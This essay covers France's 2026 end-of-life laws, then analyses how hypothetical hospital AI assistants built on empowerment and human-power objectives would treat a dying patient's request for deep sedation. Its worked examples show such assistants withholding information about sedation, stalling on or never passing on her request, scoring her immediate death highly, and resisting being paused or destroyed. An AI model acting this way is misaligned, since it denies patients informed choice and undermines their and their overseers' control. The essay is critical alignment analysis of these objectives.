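France passed two end-of-life laws in 2026. The palliative care law passed on May 26 with almost unanimous support. It aims to ensure equal access to palliative care and provides €1.794 billion in new funding up to 2034, according to Parlons fin de vie's *L’égal accès de tous à l’accompagnement et aux soins palliatifs* (2026). The law on aid in dying followed on August 18. The medical journalist Jérôme Robillard reports that deputies had approved it by 291 votes to 241.

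Neither law changed the grounds for continuous deep sedation. The official text of the palliative care law, *Loi no 2026-404 du 26 mai 2026* (2026), made two small amendments to the article that creates the right:

- Patients may now receive the sedation in a new kind of palliative care house, for people who cannot stay at home but do not need a hospital unit. Homes, hospitals and nursing homes already qualified.
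- The "multidisciplinary" team looking after the patient now checks the legal conditions, where the old wording referred to the "healthcare" team.

A third change affects decisions to stop treatment, and so also sedation for patients who cannot express their wishes. The law now describes the collegial procedure for these decisions as a consultation between the doctor and the available members of the care team, including the patient's general practitioner where possible. It does not mention the outside consultant, whose role therefore depends on the government regulations that set out the details.

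The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l’aide à mourir* (2026), the final text of the aid-in-dying law, does not change the sedation article. It allows aid in dying for adults who are French or live in France, can decide freely, and have a serious and incurable illness that threatens their life and has reached an advanced or terminal phase. Their suffering must be refractory, or unbearable to them if they have refused or stopped treatment. Psychological suffering alone never qualifies. The sedation article refers only to suffering, so it does not expressly exclude patients with existential distress.

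The Constitutional Council approved the law with three reservations, listed in AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026), a legal note from the Paris public hospitals. A private institution may keep the procedure off its premises if the procedure plainly conflicts with the institution's mission and other institutions can meet local needs. Pharmacists may refuse to take part. If the patient has a legal guardian, the doctor must consider the guardian's observations.

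By early December 2026, the law was in force, but nobody could use it yet because it still needed decrees on the procedure, the supervisory commission and the information system. The HAS recommendations on lethal drugs, published on November 18, let the patient choose between swallowing the drug and receiving it intravenously (Robillard, 2026, *La Haute Autorité de santé détaille le cadre pharmaceutique des substances létales*). The health minister, Stéphanie Rist, confirmed on November 3 that the system should start in January 2027. Yophy (2026), in *Aide à mourir*, cautions that this date does not guarantee an immediate response to every request everywhere in France.

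On December 2 the main decree was still a draft. Robillard (2026), in *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*, reports that if a patient who has asked for aid in dying also wants palliative care, the doctor must contact specialist teams, and if they cannot provide it, the aid-in-dying procedure ends. This rule is meant to stop people from dying because care was unavailable, but it could leave a patient with neither palliative care nor aid in dying, and it gives patients a reason to say they do not want palliative care.

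The palliative care law also needs regulations, including ones on the collegial procedure, personal care plans and staff training. Four caregiver organizations complained in November that these were still missing while work on aid in dying moved ahead, according to *La HAS publie ses recommandations pour l’« aide à mourir »* (2026), an article on Gènéthique, a bioethics site critical of aid in dying.

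By contrast, the British Parliament rejected an assisted dying bill for England and Wales on September 11, 2026 (Euronews, *UK lawmakers reject assisted dying bill for England and Wales*, 2026).

### Choosing between sedation and aid in dying

Once the decrees appear, some French patients will be able to choose between the two:

| | Continuous deep sedation | Aid in dying |
|---|---|---|
| How near death must be | Near, or near once a treatment stops | No limit in days or weeks, but the illness must be advanced or terminal |
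| Time of death | Depends on the illness and any treatment stopped | A day the patient chooses |
| Awareness | Ends when sedation deepens, often hours or days before death | Lasts until the drug takes effect |
| Changing her mind | Possible until she falls asleep; after that, others would have to wake her | Possible until she takes the drug |
| Who acts | Doctors and nurses | The patient, or a doctor or nurse if she is physically unable |
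| If she can no longer decide | Still possible | Not possible |

Ruth's position changes most. Her life expectancy is too long for the 2016 right, but she would probably qualify for aid in dying, because her cancer is incurable and nothing relieves her pain. She would have no right to be kept asleep until she died, but she would be allowed to take a lethal drug. The rule makes some sense if it is meant to stop doctors from causing death by dehydration and calling it palliative care. It is strange from Ruth's side, because she might have preferred six weeks of sleep with a drip, or lighter sedation with time awake, though her doctors can still offer either as ordinary care.

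Helen, by contrast, may run out of time. After her written request, the doctor has up to 15 days to decide, and she must then wait at least two more before confirming. That could take 17 days, and she has ten left. If he decided on the day she asked, she could confirm two days later, but she would still need a clear mind on the day she took the drug. Delirium is common near death, and a single night of it could prevent her from taking the drug. Her doctors could still sedate her on the basis of an advance directive.

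If Helen were in time for both sedation and aid in dying, she would lose the same waking hours with either, provided they began on the same day. Sedation would give her daughter some days at the bedside, which might comfort or exhaust the daughter, and would leave a small chance that the doctors would find a reason to wake Helen. Helen could refuse aid in dying until the last moment, but after that nobody could undo it.

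Having to act herself may matter as much to her as the timing. Some patients would be relieved to be in charge, while others would rather fall asleep under a nurse's care than swallow something they know will kill them. Karim cannot lift a cup, so a doctor or nurse would have to give him the drug. He could instead ask for deep sedation and have his ventilator switched off. Either way, he would probably die the same afternoon, asleep, after someone else had acted at his request.

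## An assistant that maximizes the patient's influence over events

Suppose Helen's hospital gives her an AI assistant that controls the lights and music in her room, tells her about treatments and passes her requests to the staff. Its designers have to decide what it should aim at.

An assistant could work out what Helen wants and help her get it. The standard model of this is an assistance game, in which an AI is uncertain what a person wants and learns it from her behavior. But the AI may learn the wrong thing. If Helen asks to sleep until she dies, she may want to be unconscious, or she may only want the choking to stop. An assistant that had never considered that she might only want relief from choking would help her become unconscious.

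In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed an assistant that increases a person's ability to affect what happens, so that it doesn't have to guess what she wants. In their example, a robot controls several doors. If it guesses wrongly which room someone wants, it opens a door she doesn't need, whereas if it tries to increase her influence, it opens every door that she can fit through and that leads somewhere new.

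### Influence in bits

Du and colleagues measured influence with a quantity called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had introduced in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. It is a channel capacity, the most information that can pass through a connection. A person's actions are the input and the state of the world some time later is the output:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*)

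Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the person's sequence of actions and *S′* is the later state. *I* is the mutual information between *A* and *S′*, the number of bits someone would learn about the actions by looking at the later state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

If Helen can pick one of four pieces of music and always gets the one she picks, her empowerment over the music is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the button is broken and the music plays at random, her empowerment is 0. With two pieces to choose from, it is 1 bit, but it falls to about 0.53 bits if sedation slurs her speech and the nurse mishears her one time in ten.

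Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it depends on what Helen could do, not on what she does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to have even when they have no bottle to open. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggest that robots could protect people by maintaining their empowerment. It is hard to define "harm" for a robot, but an injured person can usually do less than a healthy one. Salge and Polani do not claim this is a complete guide to ethical behavior.

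Designers also have to choose which differences count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects the relevant parts of the future state. If the sensor selected pain, empowerment would measure only how much Helen could change her pain. A button that doubled her pain would add as much empowerment as one that halved it, so this sensor would not make the assistant relieve her pain.

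### The 2020 and 2024 systems

Du and colleagues first tested their assistant on a simulated person surrounded by blocks too heavy for her to move. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where she wanted to go. It estimated her empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The researchers compared it with assistants that inferred her goal from her movements. When blocks hemmed her in at the center of the grid, the results were:

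| What the assistant did | Reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred her goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximized her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that tried to infer her goal failed when they pushed a block onto the square she wanted, because she then waited beside it and gave them no further clue. The assistant that maximized her empowerment was slower but avoided this failure, so that approach looks most useful when the assistant has little idea what a person wants.

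In the second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot program. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the end points were spread. The copilot earned a reward for successful landings and, in one version, a small bonus for empowerment. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 percent, mainly by making the craft steadier. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because landing would have left the craft with fewer places to go.

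*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a successor, Empowerment via Successor Representations. It measures "effective empowerment", or how much a person's actions influence the future given how she actually behaves. One learned model predicts future states from the situation and her action, and another predicts them from the situation alone. The more that knowing her action improves the prediction, the more influence she has. The assistant adds up this influence over time, with less weight on the distant future.

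The researchers tested the new method on block puzzles with up to ten blocks and on Overcooked, a cooking game, using simulated people in both. It did about as well as the 2020 method on the easiest puzzle. On the harder ones, the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In a cramped Overcooked kitchen, the new method scored 91, the random assistant 69 and the 2020 method 5.

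The 2024 paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and that they could reach any state given unlimited time. Neither assumption fits Helen, who wants relief far more than most other things and has ten days.

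*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied a related measure to language models. Under some assumptions, its method trains an assistant to write the parts of a text where the person's choice would make little difference. Such an assistant might fill in Helen's address on an advance directive and leave her to write which treatments she wants.

### Helen's ten days

None of these researchers tested medical choices. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from their papers.

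When Helen is awake, she has the strength for one main activity a day. She can talk with her daughter, phone her brother, dictate a letter or sit by the window. These are four distinct outcomes, so each day is worth 2 bits. Under light sedation, she can only talk a little or doze, which is worth 1 bit. Under deep sedation, nothing she does has any effect.

| Condition | Bits per day | Total over ten days |
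|---|---|---|
| Awake | 2 | 20 |
| Light sedation | 1 | 10 |
| Deep sedation | 0 | 0 |

Four options a day for ten days make 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, and the total of 20 is the base-2 logarithm of that number. It is also the maximum under the version of the measure used in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026). That version counts influence over the whole sequence of states and lets the person react to events along the way.

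Pain does not appear in the table. If Helen chokes all day but can still choose among her four activities, the day is worth 2 bits, the same as if she were comfortable. An assistant that maximized the total would therefore oppose even light sedation, however much she suffered.

The score also doesn't reflect what her choices mean to her. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over irrelevant things to one that lets a person attain every goal she might have. A tablet with 1,024 wallpapers would give Helen 10 bits, while a button that let her call either her daughter or her brother would give her 1 bit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly criticizes the measure for ignoring whether people attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham's human power metric counts attainable goals instead.

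Deep sedation until death scores the same as immediate death. Salge and colleagues wrote that, in terms of empowerment, losing all of it is equivalent to dying. Arima reached a similar view of permanent unconsciousness by considering what the patient experiences. But the measure doesn't count the doctors' ability to wake Helen, because she could not ask them to.

### When relief scores higher

The objective sometimes favors treatment, because pain can reduce what a person can do. Suppose choking exhausts Helen so much that she can manage only two of her four activities. Each day is then worth 1 bit, and ten days are worth 10. If a treatment restored all four activities but shortened her life by two days, she would have eight days worth 2 bits each, or 16 in total, so the assistant would recommend it.

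More generally, let Helen have *T* days left at *b* bits a day, and let treatment give her *r* bits a day but cost *d* days. Relief scores higher when

(*T* − *d*) × *r* > *T* × *b*,

or, put differently, when the fraction of her remaining life that she loses is smaller than 1 − *b*/*r*. In this example the limit is one half, so the treatment could cost her anything up to five days.

This assistant agrees with Pius XII and Devlin that a patient may accept relief that shortens her life. They thought relief from pain was valuable in itself, whereas the assistant values it only because Helen can do more without the pain. It would reject a treatment that stopped her choking but left her just as exhausted if that treatment shortened her life by even an hour.

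The assistant could also favor a shorter life than Helen wants. If the treatment shortened her life by four days, it would still score higher, at 12 bits to 10. Helen might prefer to put up with the choking because her daughter's birthday is on the eighth day, but the assistant would give that day no extra weight.

Temporary sedation can also give the higher score. Suppose Helen sleeps through one day, wakes rested enough to have 2 bits a day for two days, and then returns to 1 bit a day for the last seven. Her total is 11, compared with 10 if she had stayed awake. Continuous deep sedation can't raise her total this way, because she never gets to use the strength she regains. If choking and light sedation each leave her with 1 bit a day, ten days of choking score the same as ten days of comfortable dozing.

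### Offering sedation and accepting it

Helen may want to know that deep sedation is available before she wants it. Empowerment seems well suited to this, since an option raises it whether or not the person uses that option. If Helen is awake and can do her usual four activities, offering sedation on the first day adds a fifth possible outcome and raises her score for that day from 2 bits to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

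If she accepts, however, she loses the other nine days, which are worth 18 bits. Let *p* be the probability that she accepts. The assistant gains by offering sedation only if 0.32 > 18 × *p*, so *p* must be below about 1.8 percent. It would therefore tell patients about sedation only if they were almost certain to refuse it.

This result depends on scoring each day as it comes. If the assistant calculated Helen's empowerment once for all ten days, a new option could never lower it, because she could always decline. The offer would add one history, in which she sleeps until she dies, to the million she already has, a gain of about a millionth of a bit. But if the assistant recalculated after she accepted and before passing on her request, her empowerment would be 0 bits if it passed the request on and at least 18 if it didn't, so it would have a reason not to. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note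 that adding up scores over the states a person passes through can change how an assistant's policy ranks, as it does in Helen's case.

Effective empowerment, the 2024 measure, would make the assistant stricter because it counts an option only to the extent that Helen's actual behavior varies. An offer she almost never accepts therefore adds almost nothing. If she otherwise chose evenly among her four activities and every day counted equally, the probability that she accepts the offer would have to be below about 1 in 390,000.

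Giving less weight to later days has the opposite effect, so the choice of horizon decides whether Helen hears about sedation. If each day counted half as much as the day before, the nine lost days would be worth about 2 bits, and the assistant would offer sedation whenever the chance of acceptance was below 16 percent. The version in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives later steps no weight, so it would have no reason to withhold the offer or to warn Helen about what she would lose.

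### Suicide and euthanasia in the debate over empowerment

The fullest discussion of death in this literature followed Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Cannell argued that a safe AI can give people more power to pursue whatever goals they have, without needing a detailed model of human values, because health, knowledge and wealth help with almost any long-term goal. He noted that someone about to die has almost no empowerment, and saw this as a reason to expect such an AI to keep people alive.

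The commenter JenniferRM asked what would happen if, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, she decided she had had enough and planned her suicide. Cannell answered that an AI optimizing only for her empowerment "would not want you to ever give up". He added that this might not matter if the AI had already made her powerful enough, and that an AI serving humanity as a whole might tolerate some suicides.

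Another participant pointed out that nobody can maximize the empowerment of a dead person, so the AI would have to persuade someone who wanted to die that life was worth living, or stop them from acting on that wish. Cannell replied that people also usually try to keep others from wanting to die. A third commenter objected that euthanasia is legal in several countries and is sometimes the right choice. Elsewhere, Cannell acknowledged that empowerment and a person's own goals do not converge if the person is suicidal.

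He nevertheless defended preventing suicide. In his example, Bob is happy until a cosmic ray causes a benign brain tumor that makes him want to die. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, so Cannell thinks an AI that shares Bob's values should intervene. Cannell also argues that suffering causes suicidal thoughts, and that nearly everyone who has them would choose to end the suffering without dying if they could.

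Bob's case is convincing because the tumor changed what he wanted without giving him a reason to want it, whereas Helen's cancer has given her a reason for what she wants. If she had signed an advance directive while healthy, asking for deep sedation should she ever choke like this, siding with her earlier self would mean sedating her. Cannell's point about suffering also supports sedation, which can end a patient's distress without killing her. But the objective he defends scores sedation until death the same as death.

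One commenter connected the suicide case with the copilot that refused to land. People often want to commit to things that reduce their options, such as a submarine trip or a protest where they are tied to a tree. The 2024 paper gives the more ordinary example of having a child, which limits parents' choices of vacation while the child is young. An assistant should not discourage people from having children.

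Cannell thought the landing game was too short to prove much. If a pilot had limited fuel and years of life ahead of her, she would keep more options by landing safely than by hovering until she crashed. This is a good answer for the pilot, and perhaps for the parents, whose child may open up possibilities later. It doesn't help Helen, who won't live long enough for giving up options now to bring her more later.

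Cannell's remedy was to use learned human values for short-term decisions and empowerment for long-term ones. That is sensible, but ten days is short-term by almost any standard, so the assistant would still have to learn what Helen wants.

### Protecting a patient from her own request

There is a good case for some resistance to requests for deep sedation. A patient may ask because she is depressed, because her son has complained about the cost of her care, or because nobody has told her that a lighter dose might be enough. She cannot reconsider once she is asleep. An assistant that tried to preserve her agency would slow down all these requests, even if it could not tell the reasons for them. Doctors do something similar when they suggest intermittent sedation with a planned waking.

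Loss of control can also be part of a patient's distress. Salge and Polani cite research linking mental health problems to situations where people's actions seem to make no difference. If Helen's distress came from having her daughter wash her, an assistant could help by finding things Helen could still do for herself, and she might then no longer want to be unconscious.

But the score doesn't depend on why the patient asks. Suppose two patients with ten days to live both ask for deep sedation. One has tried lighter sedation without success, said goodbye to her family and repeated her request on three mornings. The other asked an hour after her son mentioned the hospital bill. Each would lose 20 bits, so the assistant would resist both requests equally. A doctor would stop applying safeguards once the doubts that justified them were resolved, but this assistant would still object after the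 first patient had settled every doubt.

A doctor who follows proportional sedation may also refuse Helen deep sleep, but he would agree if lighter sedation failed. The assistant would have no reason to agree even then, because her continued choking would not change the score.

Protection for misinformed patients is weaker than it first appears. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. Klyubin's measure does not take accuracy into account. If Helen wrongly believed that midazolam would kill her within an hour, she would still have her four activities and her 2 bits a day. The assistant would gain nothing by correcting a mistake that kept her awake, and under the 1.8 percent rule it might have reason not to mention sedation at all. Hiding that option would make it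 harder for her doctors to get the informed consent they need.

Designers could add suffering to the objective, much as Du and colleagues combined empowerment with a reward for landing. Suppose each bit adds one point and each day of choking subtracts *k* points. A day awake and choking then scores 2 − *k*, and a day of deep sedation scores 0, so sedation wins if *k* is greater than 2. No single value of *k* would suit both Freud, who preferred to think in torment and would have set it low, and Helen, who might set it high. The assistant would again have to find out what each patient wants. This is easier with Helen than with the simulated person waiting beside her block, because the assistant can ask Helen.

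## An assistant that maximizes the number of goals a patient could attain

An assistant that maximizes Helen's influence over events places no value on her getting what she wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes counting the goals a person could attain instead. The formulas below come from their August 2026 revision, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

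Their assistant predicts how Helen would act if she had a given goal, works out how likely she would be to attain it, and repeats this for every goal she might have. It does not try to find out what she actually wants. Heitzig and Potham chose this approach because people's goals change and their behavior does not reliably reveal them.

### From one goal to long-term power

A goal is a set of states of the world. "Talk with my daughter" consists of all the states in which Helen is talking with her daughter. Her capability for a goal is 1 once she has attained it, and before that it is

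*C* = γₕ × E[*C′*]

*C′* is her capability one step later, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γₕ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later success count for less. If the model ends before she attains the goal, *C* is 0. With γₕ = 0.99 per day and an 80 percent chance of reaching her brother by phone tomorrow, her capability for that goal is about 0.79.

Individual power adds up the capabilities for all her possible goals:

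*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

Four certain goals give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as Klyubin's measure gave for her four activities. The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favor, someone who can be sure of attaining either of two goals has 1 bit, while someone with a 50% chance of attaining any of four has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

Two more formulas combine people and then moments in time:

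*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−η*P*))^ρ]

The sum for *P* runs over people, and the sum for *L* runs over the present and all later steps *t*. A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power, a larger η evens out power more over time, and a larger ρ makes the assistant more averse to uncertainty. The factor γᵣ sets how much weight the assistant gives the future. With ξ = 1, the loss from reducing one patient from two options to one outweighs any gain to a single neighbor who already had two. Gains to two such neighbors could together outweigh that loss if each ended up with more than four options.

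The assistant then chooses among its actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely:

probability of an action ∝ (E[2^(−*L*)])^(−β)

where *L* is the long-term power in the state the action leads to. When ρ is 1, the quantity in brackets is the expected total cost of what follows. If β is 5 and one action costs twice as much as another, the assistant is 32 times as likely to choose the cheaper one. Heitzig and Potham did not want it always to take the best-scoring action, because the metric may miss something important about power.

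The 2025 version was tested in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although it did not know where she wanted to go. Neither paper tests the metric on medical decisions.

### Helen's ten days, and what happens when she dies

The following calculation, like the one for Klyubin's measure, uses invented numbers. It includes only Helen, sets ξ, η and ρ to 1, and ignores discounting because γₕ and γᵣ are close to 1. Each day adds a penalty of 1 divided by the number of goals she could attain. The penalty is 1/4 for an awake day on which she could certainly attain four goals. It is 1 for a day of deep sedation, under the 2025 paper's assumption that a person in a coma can still attain one goal, staying alive.

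Neither paper models a person's death. In the general framework, the world runs for a finite number of steps and stops in a final state, whose cost counts once. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so being dead attains a goal too and costs 1. But some of the papers' examples include losses that last, such as a permanent coma or the destruction of the robot, and these count again at every step. Designers could treat death either way:

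| | Total cost if death ends the model | Total cost if death lasts until day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Awake for ten days | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Awake for eight days | 3 | 14 |
| Deeply sedated for ten days | 11 | 20 |
| Immediate death | 1 | 20 |

If death ends the model, a shorter life scores better, because the metric counts only shortfalls from unlimited power, so every day adds a penalty, however good the day is. This is reasonable for comparing futures of equal length but disastrous when one ends early. With β = 5, the value at the end of training in the grid world, the assistant would be about 525 times as likely to take an action that killed Helen at once as one that let her live her ten days awake.

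If death is permanent, a longer life scores better, and sedation until death scores the same as dying immediately. The two are also equivalent under Arima and Klyubin's measure. The preference for survival fits related work on agents that maximize their own abilities. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) equates an agent's empowerment with the number of skills it could carry out from its present state, and lists survival among the properties that theory predicts and the paper's method can produce.

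The model's end date, day 20, is arbitrary, but it affects how strongly the assistant resists sedation. With β = 5, an assistant choosing between keeping Helen awake and having her sedated would choose sedation about 9 percent of the time. If the model ran for 1,000 days, her ten days would hardly matter compared with the 990 days after her death. The costs would be 992.5 and 1,000, and the assistant would choose sedation about 49 percent of the time.

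An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests that a person's life expectancy could determine how much her later power counts. That would again change how strongly the assistant resists, but a day of deep sedation would still count as great a loss as a day of being dead.

Unless otherwise noted, the remaining calculations assume that death lasts until day 20, because nobody would knowingly build an assistant that scored Helen's immediate death as the best outcome.

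### Relief as one goal among many

Unlike Klyubin's measure, this one can count relief directly. The designers could add "free of choking" to Helen's list of goals. They would have to write "alive and free of choking", because otherwise she would be certain to attain the goal by dying.

An awake day with all four activities and no choking then has a cost of 1/5 instead of 1/4. A day under deep sedation still has a cost of 1, because relief is the only goal she attains. Under light sedation she can talk a little, doze and breathe comfortably, so she attains three goals and the cost is 1/3. The assistant would still prefer her awake and choking to lightly sedated and comfortable, because light sedation gains her one goal and loses her two.

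The new goal does help when choking has already exhausted her. Suppose she can manage only two activities, and a treatment would stop the choking but leave her just as tired. An assistant using Klyubin's measure would not shorten her life by even an hour to give her the treatment, but an assistant with the new goal would shorten it by up to two and a half days, because the treatment lowers the penalty for each day from 1/2 to 1/3.

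If the treatment also restored her other two activities, the assistant would accept a loss of up to 3.75 days, compared with five under Klyubin's measure. The daily penalty falls by 0.5 when Helen goes from one attainable goal to two, but by only another 0.3 when she goes from two to five. The assistant therefore gives more weight to keeping her from having no options than to giving her many.

These results depend on how the designers write the list of goals. If they divided relief into freedom from choking, pain, fear and nausea, a day of deep sedation would attain four goals and score as well as a day awake on which she suffered all four symptoms. The 2026 paper acknowledges that some goals may have many more variations than others, and suggests treating every possible state of the world as a goal. That would remove the designers' discretion, but a choice of 1,024 wallpapers on a tablet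 would then count as 1,024 goals, the kind of mistake that made Klyubin's measure unattractive.

### Offering sedation

The 2025 paper contains a case close to Helen's, in which a robot can give a person a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases her power because she could then choose a coma, but taking it would leave her able to attain only one goal. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if she could otherwise attain 100 goals and γᵣ is 0.99, the robot will give her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million. The 2026 version also concludes, without a calculation, that an assistant that cares about her future power will supply the means of self-harm only if she will most probably not use them.

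Offering Helen deep sedation adds a fifth goal on the first day and lowers that day's cost by 0.05. If she accepts, she loses nine waking days, each of which raises the cost by 0.75. The assistant therefore offers sedation only if the probability that she accepts is below about 0.7 percent, compared with 1.8 percent under Klyubin's measure.

The assistant also has trouble estimating that probability, because whether Helen would accept depends on her goals, and it forms no beliefs about them. The 2025 version averages over a person's possible goals as if they were equally likely. With five goals, it would put the chance that she wants sedation at 20 percent and would not mention sedation.

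Even without this problem, the assistant might tell a tired patient about only a few treatments. Heitzig and Potham prove that the assistant limits the number of options it presents, because people make more mistakes when choosing from long lists. In their model, someone who chooses fairly reliably gets about 19 options, while someone exhausted enough to choose badly might get two. A short list makes choosing easier for an exhausted patient, but the assistant decides which treatments are on it.

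The metric does give the assistant some reason to inform Helen. If she wrongly believed that morphine would kill her within an hour, she would refuse it even when she wanted relief, so correcting her would make her more able to attain relief without making her less able to attain her other goals. As under Klyubin's measure, the assistant would have no such reason to correct a mistaken fear of midazolam. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the related problem that their assistant may sometimes mislead people about one another's behavior when this increases human power.

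### Orders and confirmation

Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to ask for confirmation before some actions, particularly irreversible ones, and eventually to obey. They illustrate this with a small game. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, but chooses the wrong one 10 percent of the time. The robot commits in advance to acting after *k* matching orders in a row. If two orders conflict, the person has to start again.

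More orders reduce mistakes but take longer. With γₕ = 0.99, the person's capability for the goal she has in mind is:

- 0.891 if the robot acts on one order;
- 0.964 if it needs two;
- 0.958 if it needs three.

The robot therefore needs two orders, the original and one confirmation. The 2025 version gave three because its formula did not count the delay in the first round of orders.

Waiting for a second order reduces the chance of a wrong action from 10 percent to about 1 percent, and would be a sensible precaution before sedation. But the errors in this game are random slips. If Helen asked for deep sedation because nobody had told her about a lighter dose, she would give the same answer when asked again.

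A more serious problem is that the proof sets γᵣ to 0, so the robot cares only about the person's power at the moment it makes its commitment. To see what happens when it cares about later days too, suppose Helen asks for deep sedation once a day, always means it, and stays awake until the assistant passes on her request. While she waits, relief counts as a fifth attainable goal, so each day costs 1/5:

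| When the assistant passes on her request | Total cost over 20 days |
|---|---|
| After one order | 19.2 |
| After two orders | 18.4 |
| After nine orders | 12.8 |
| Never | 12.5 |

Each further confirmation the assistant asks for raises its score, and refusing scores highest. According to the 2025 paper, an assistant that gives weight to the future will ask for more confirmations, because delay preserves the person's later power. In Helen's case, it would keep asking until she died.

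An assistant that ignored the future would promise to obey, because the promise gives her a fifth attainable goal today. But when the time came to keep it, relaying her request would lead to a state that carries a penalty of 1, while doing nothing would lead to one with a penalty of at most 1/4. The robot in the game obeys because its commitment binds it, so the result doesn't show that an assistant would obey a request for irreversible sedation if nothing had already bound it to do so.

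The 2026 paper also argues that a robot that can commit to a policy in advance will usually do so, because people plan better when they know how it will react. But the robot would choose the policy that scores best on its own objective. Helen's assistant would tell her in advance that it does not pass on requests for deep sedation, so she would at least know to ask a nurse.

### Weighting goals by what the patient probably wants

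In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to take Helen's wishes into account. The assistant would replace the plain sum over goals with one that gives more weight to the goals she probably has, and would update the weights as it learned about her. Depending on how fast it learned, it would fall somewhere between an assistant that only preserves her power and one that only helps with what she wants.

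Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure that Helen wants relief above all, and divides the other 10 percent among her four activities. If it refuses sedation, she can attain goals with a total weight of 0.1, so each of her ten days carries a penalty of 1/0.1 = 10. A sedated day carries a penalty of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so sedation now scores far better than refusal.

But the assistant would still have a reason to stall. While Helen waits for the promised sedation, every goal is attainable and the day's penalty is 1, slightly less than that of a sedated day. The assistant would do best to promise sedation and deliver it only on the last day. Lowering γₕ would correct this, because relief tomorrow would count for noticeably less than relief today. But a lower γₕ would also reduce the value of anything that can only come later, such as being awake for her daughter's birthday on the eighth day.

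The initial weights also matter, because sedation scores better than refusal whenever relief has more than half the total weight. If the designers took the weights from the British survey in which 65 percent would choose complete unconsciousness for themselves or a relative, the assistant would favor deep sedation before Helen had said anything. She might, like Freud, prefer to bear pain and keep a clear mind.

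An assistant that relies entirely on learning what Helen wants is playing an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a cooperative game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The robot does not know at first what that reward depends on, so the human's behavior gives it evidence about what to do. Relief can therefore count as much in the assistant's reward as it does in Helen's, and her request for sedation does not threaten the assistant's score.

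An assistance game can also give the robot a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that is uncertain about what a person values and could disable its own off switch. If the person tries to switch it off, that is evidence it was about to do something she would not want, so the robot gains by leaving the switch working, provided she is "not too irrational". The robot that maximizes human power usually allows people to pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently end its help. In one numerical example in the 2026 paper, it leaves even the pause button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step is below about one in eleven.

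An assistant that is uncertain about what a patient wants has a good reason to start with light sedation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principle that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about human preferences, and the assistant can't learn more from a patient's behavior while she is deeply sedated. If Helen says after a night of light sedation that she still wants to be unconscious, the assistant learns that stopping the choking was not enough.

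Learning the patient's goal quickly enough is harder. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, 2026) note that computing the best strategy during an assistance game is generally intractable. They identify a class of games in which one step is enough, because the person chooses an action that reveals her goal and the robot infers the goal from that action. For example, Helen could say "stop the choking" rather than "put me to sleep", even if either request would lead to midazolam. The researchers tested the method on a simple block-building task, and a dying patient may be too tired to choose her words this carefully. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for repeated interactions, but Helen can choose sedation until death only once.

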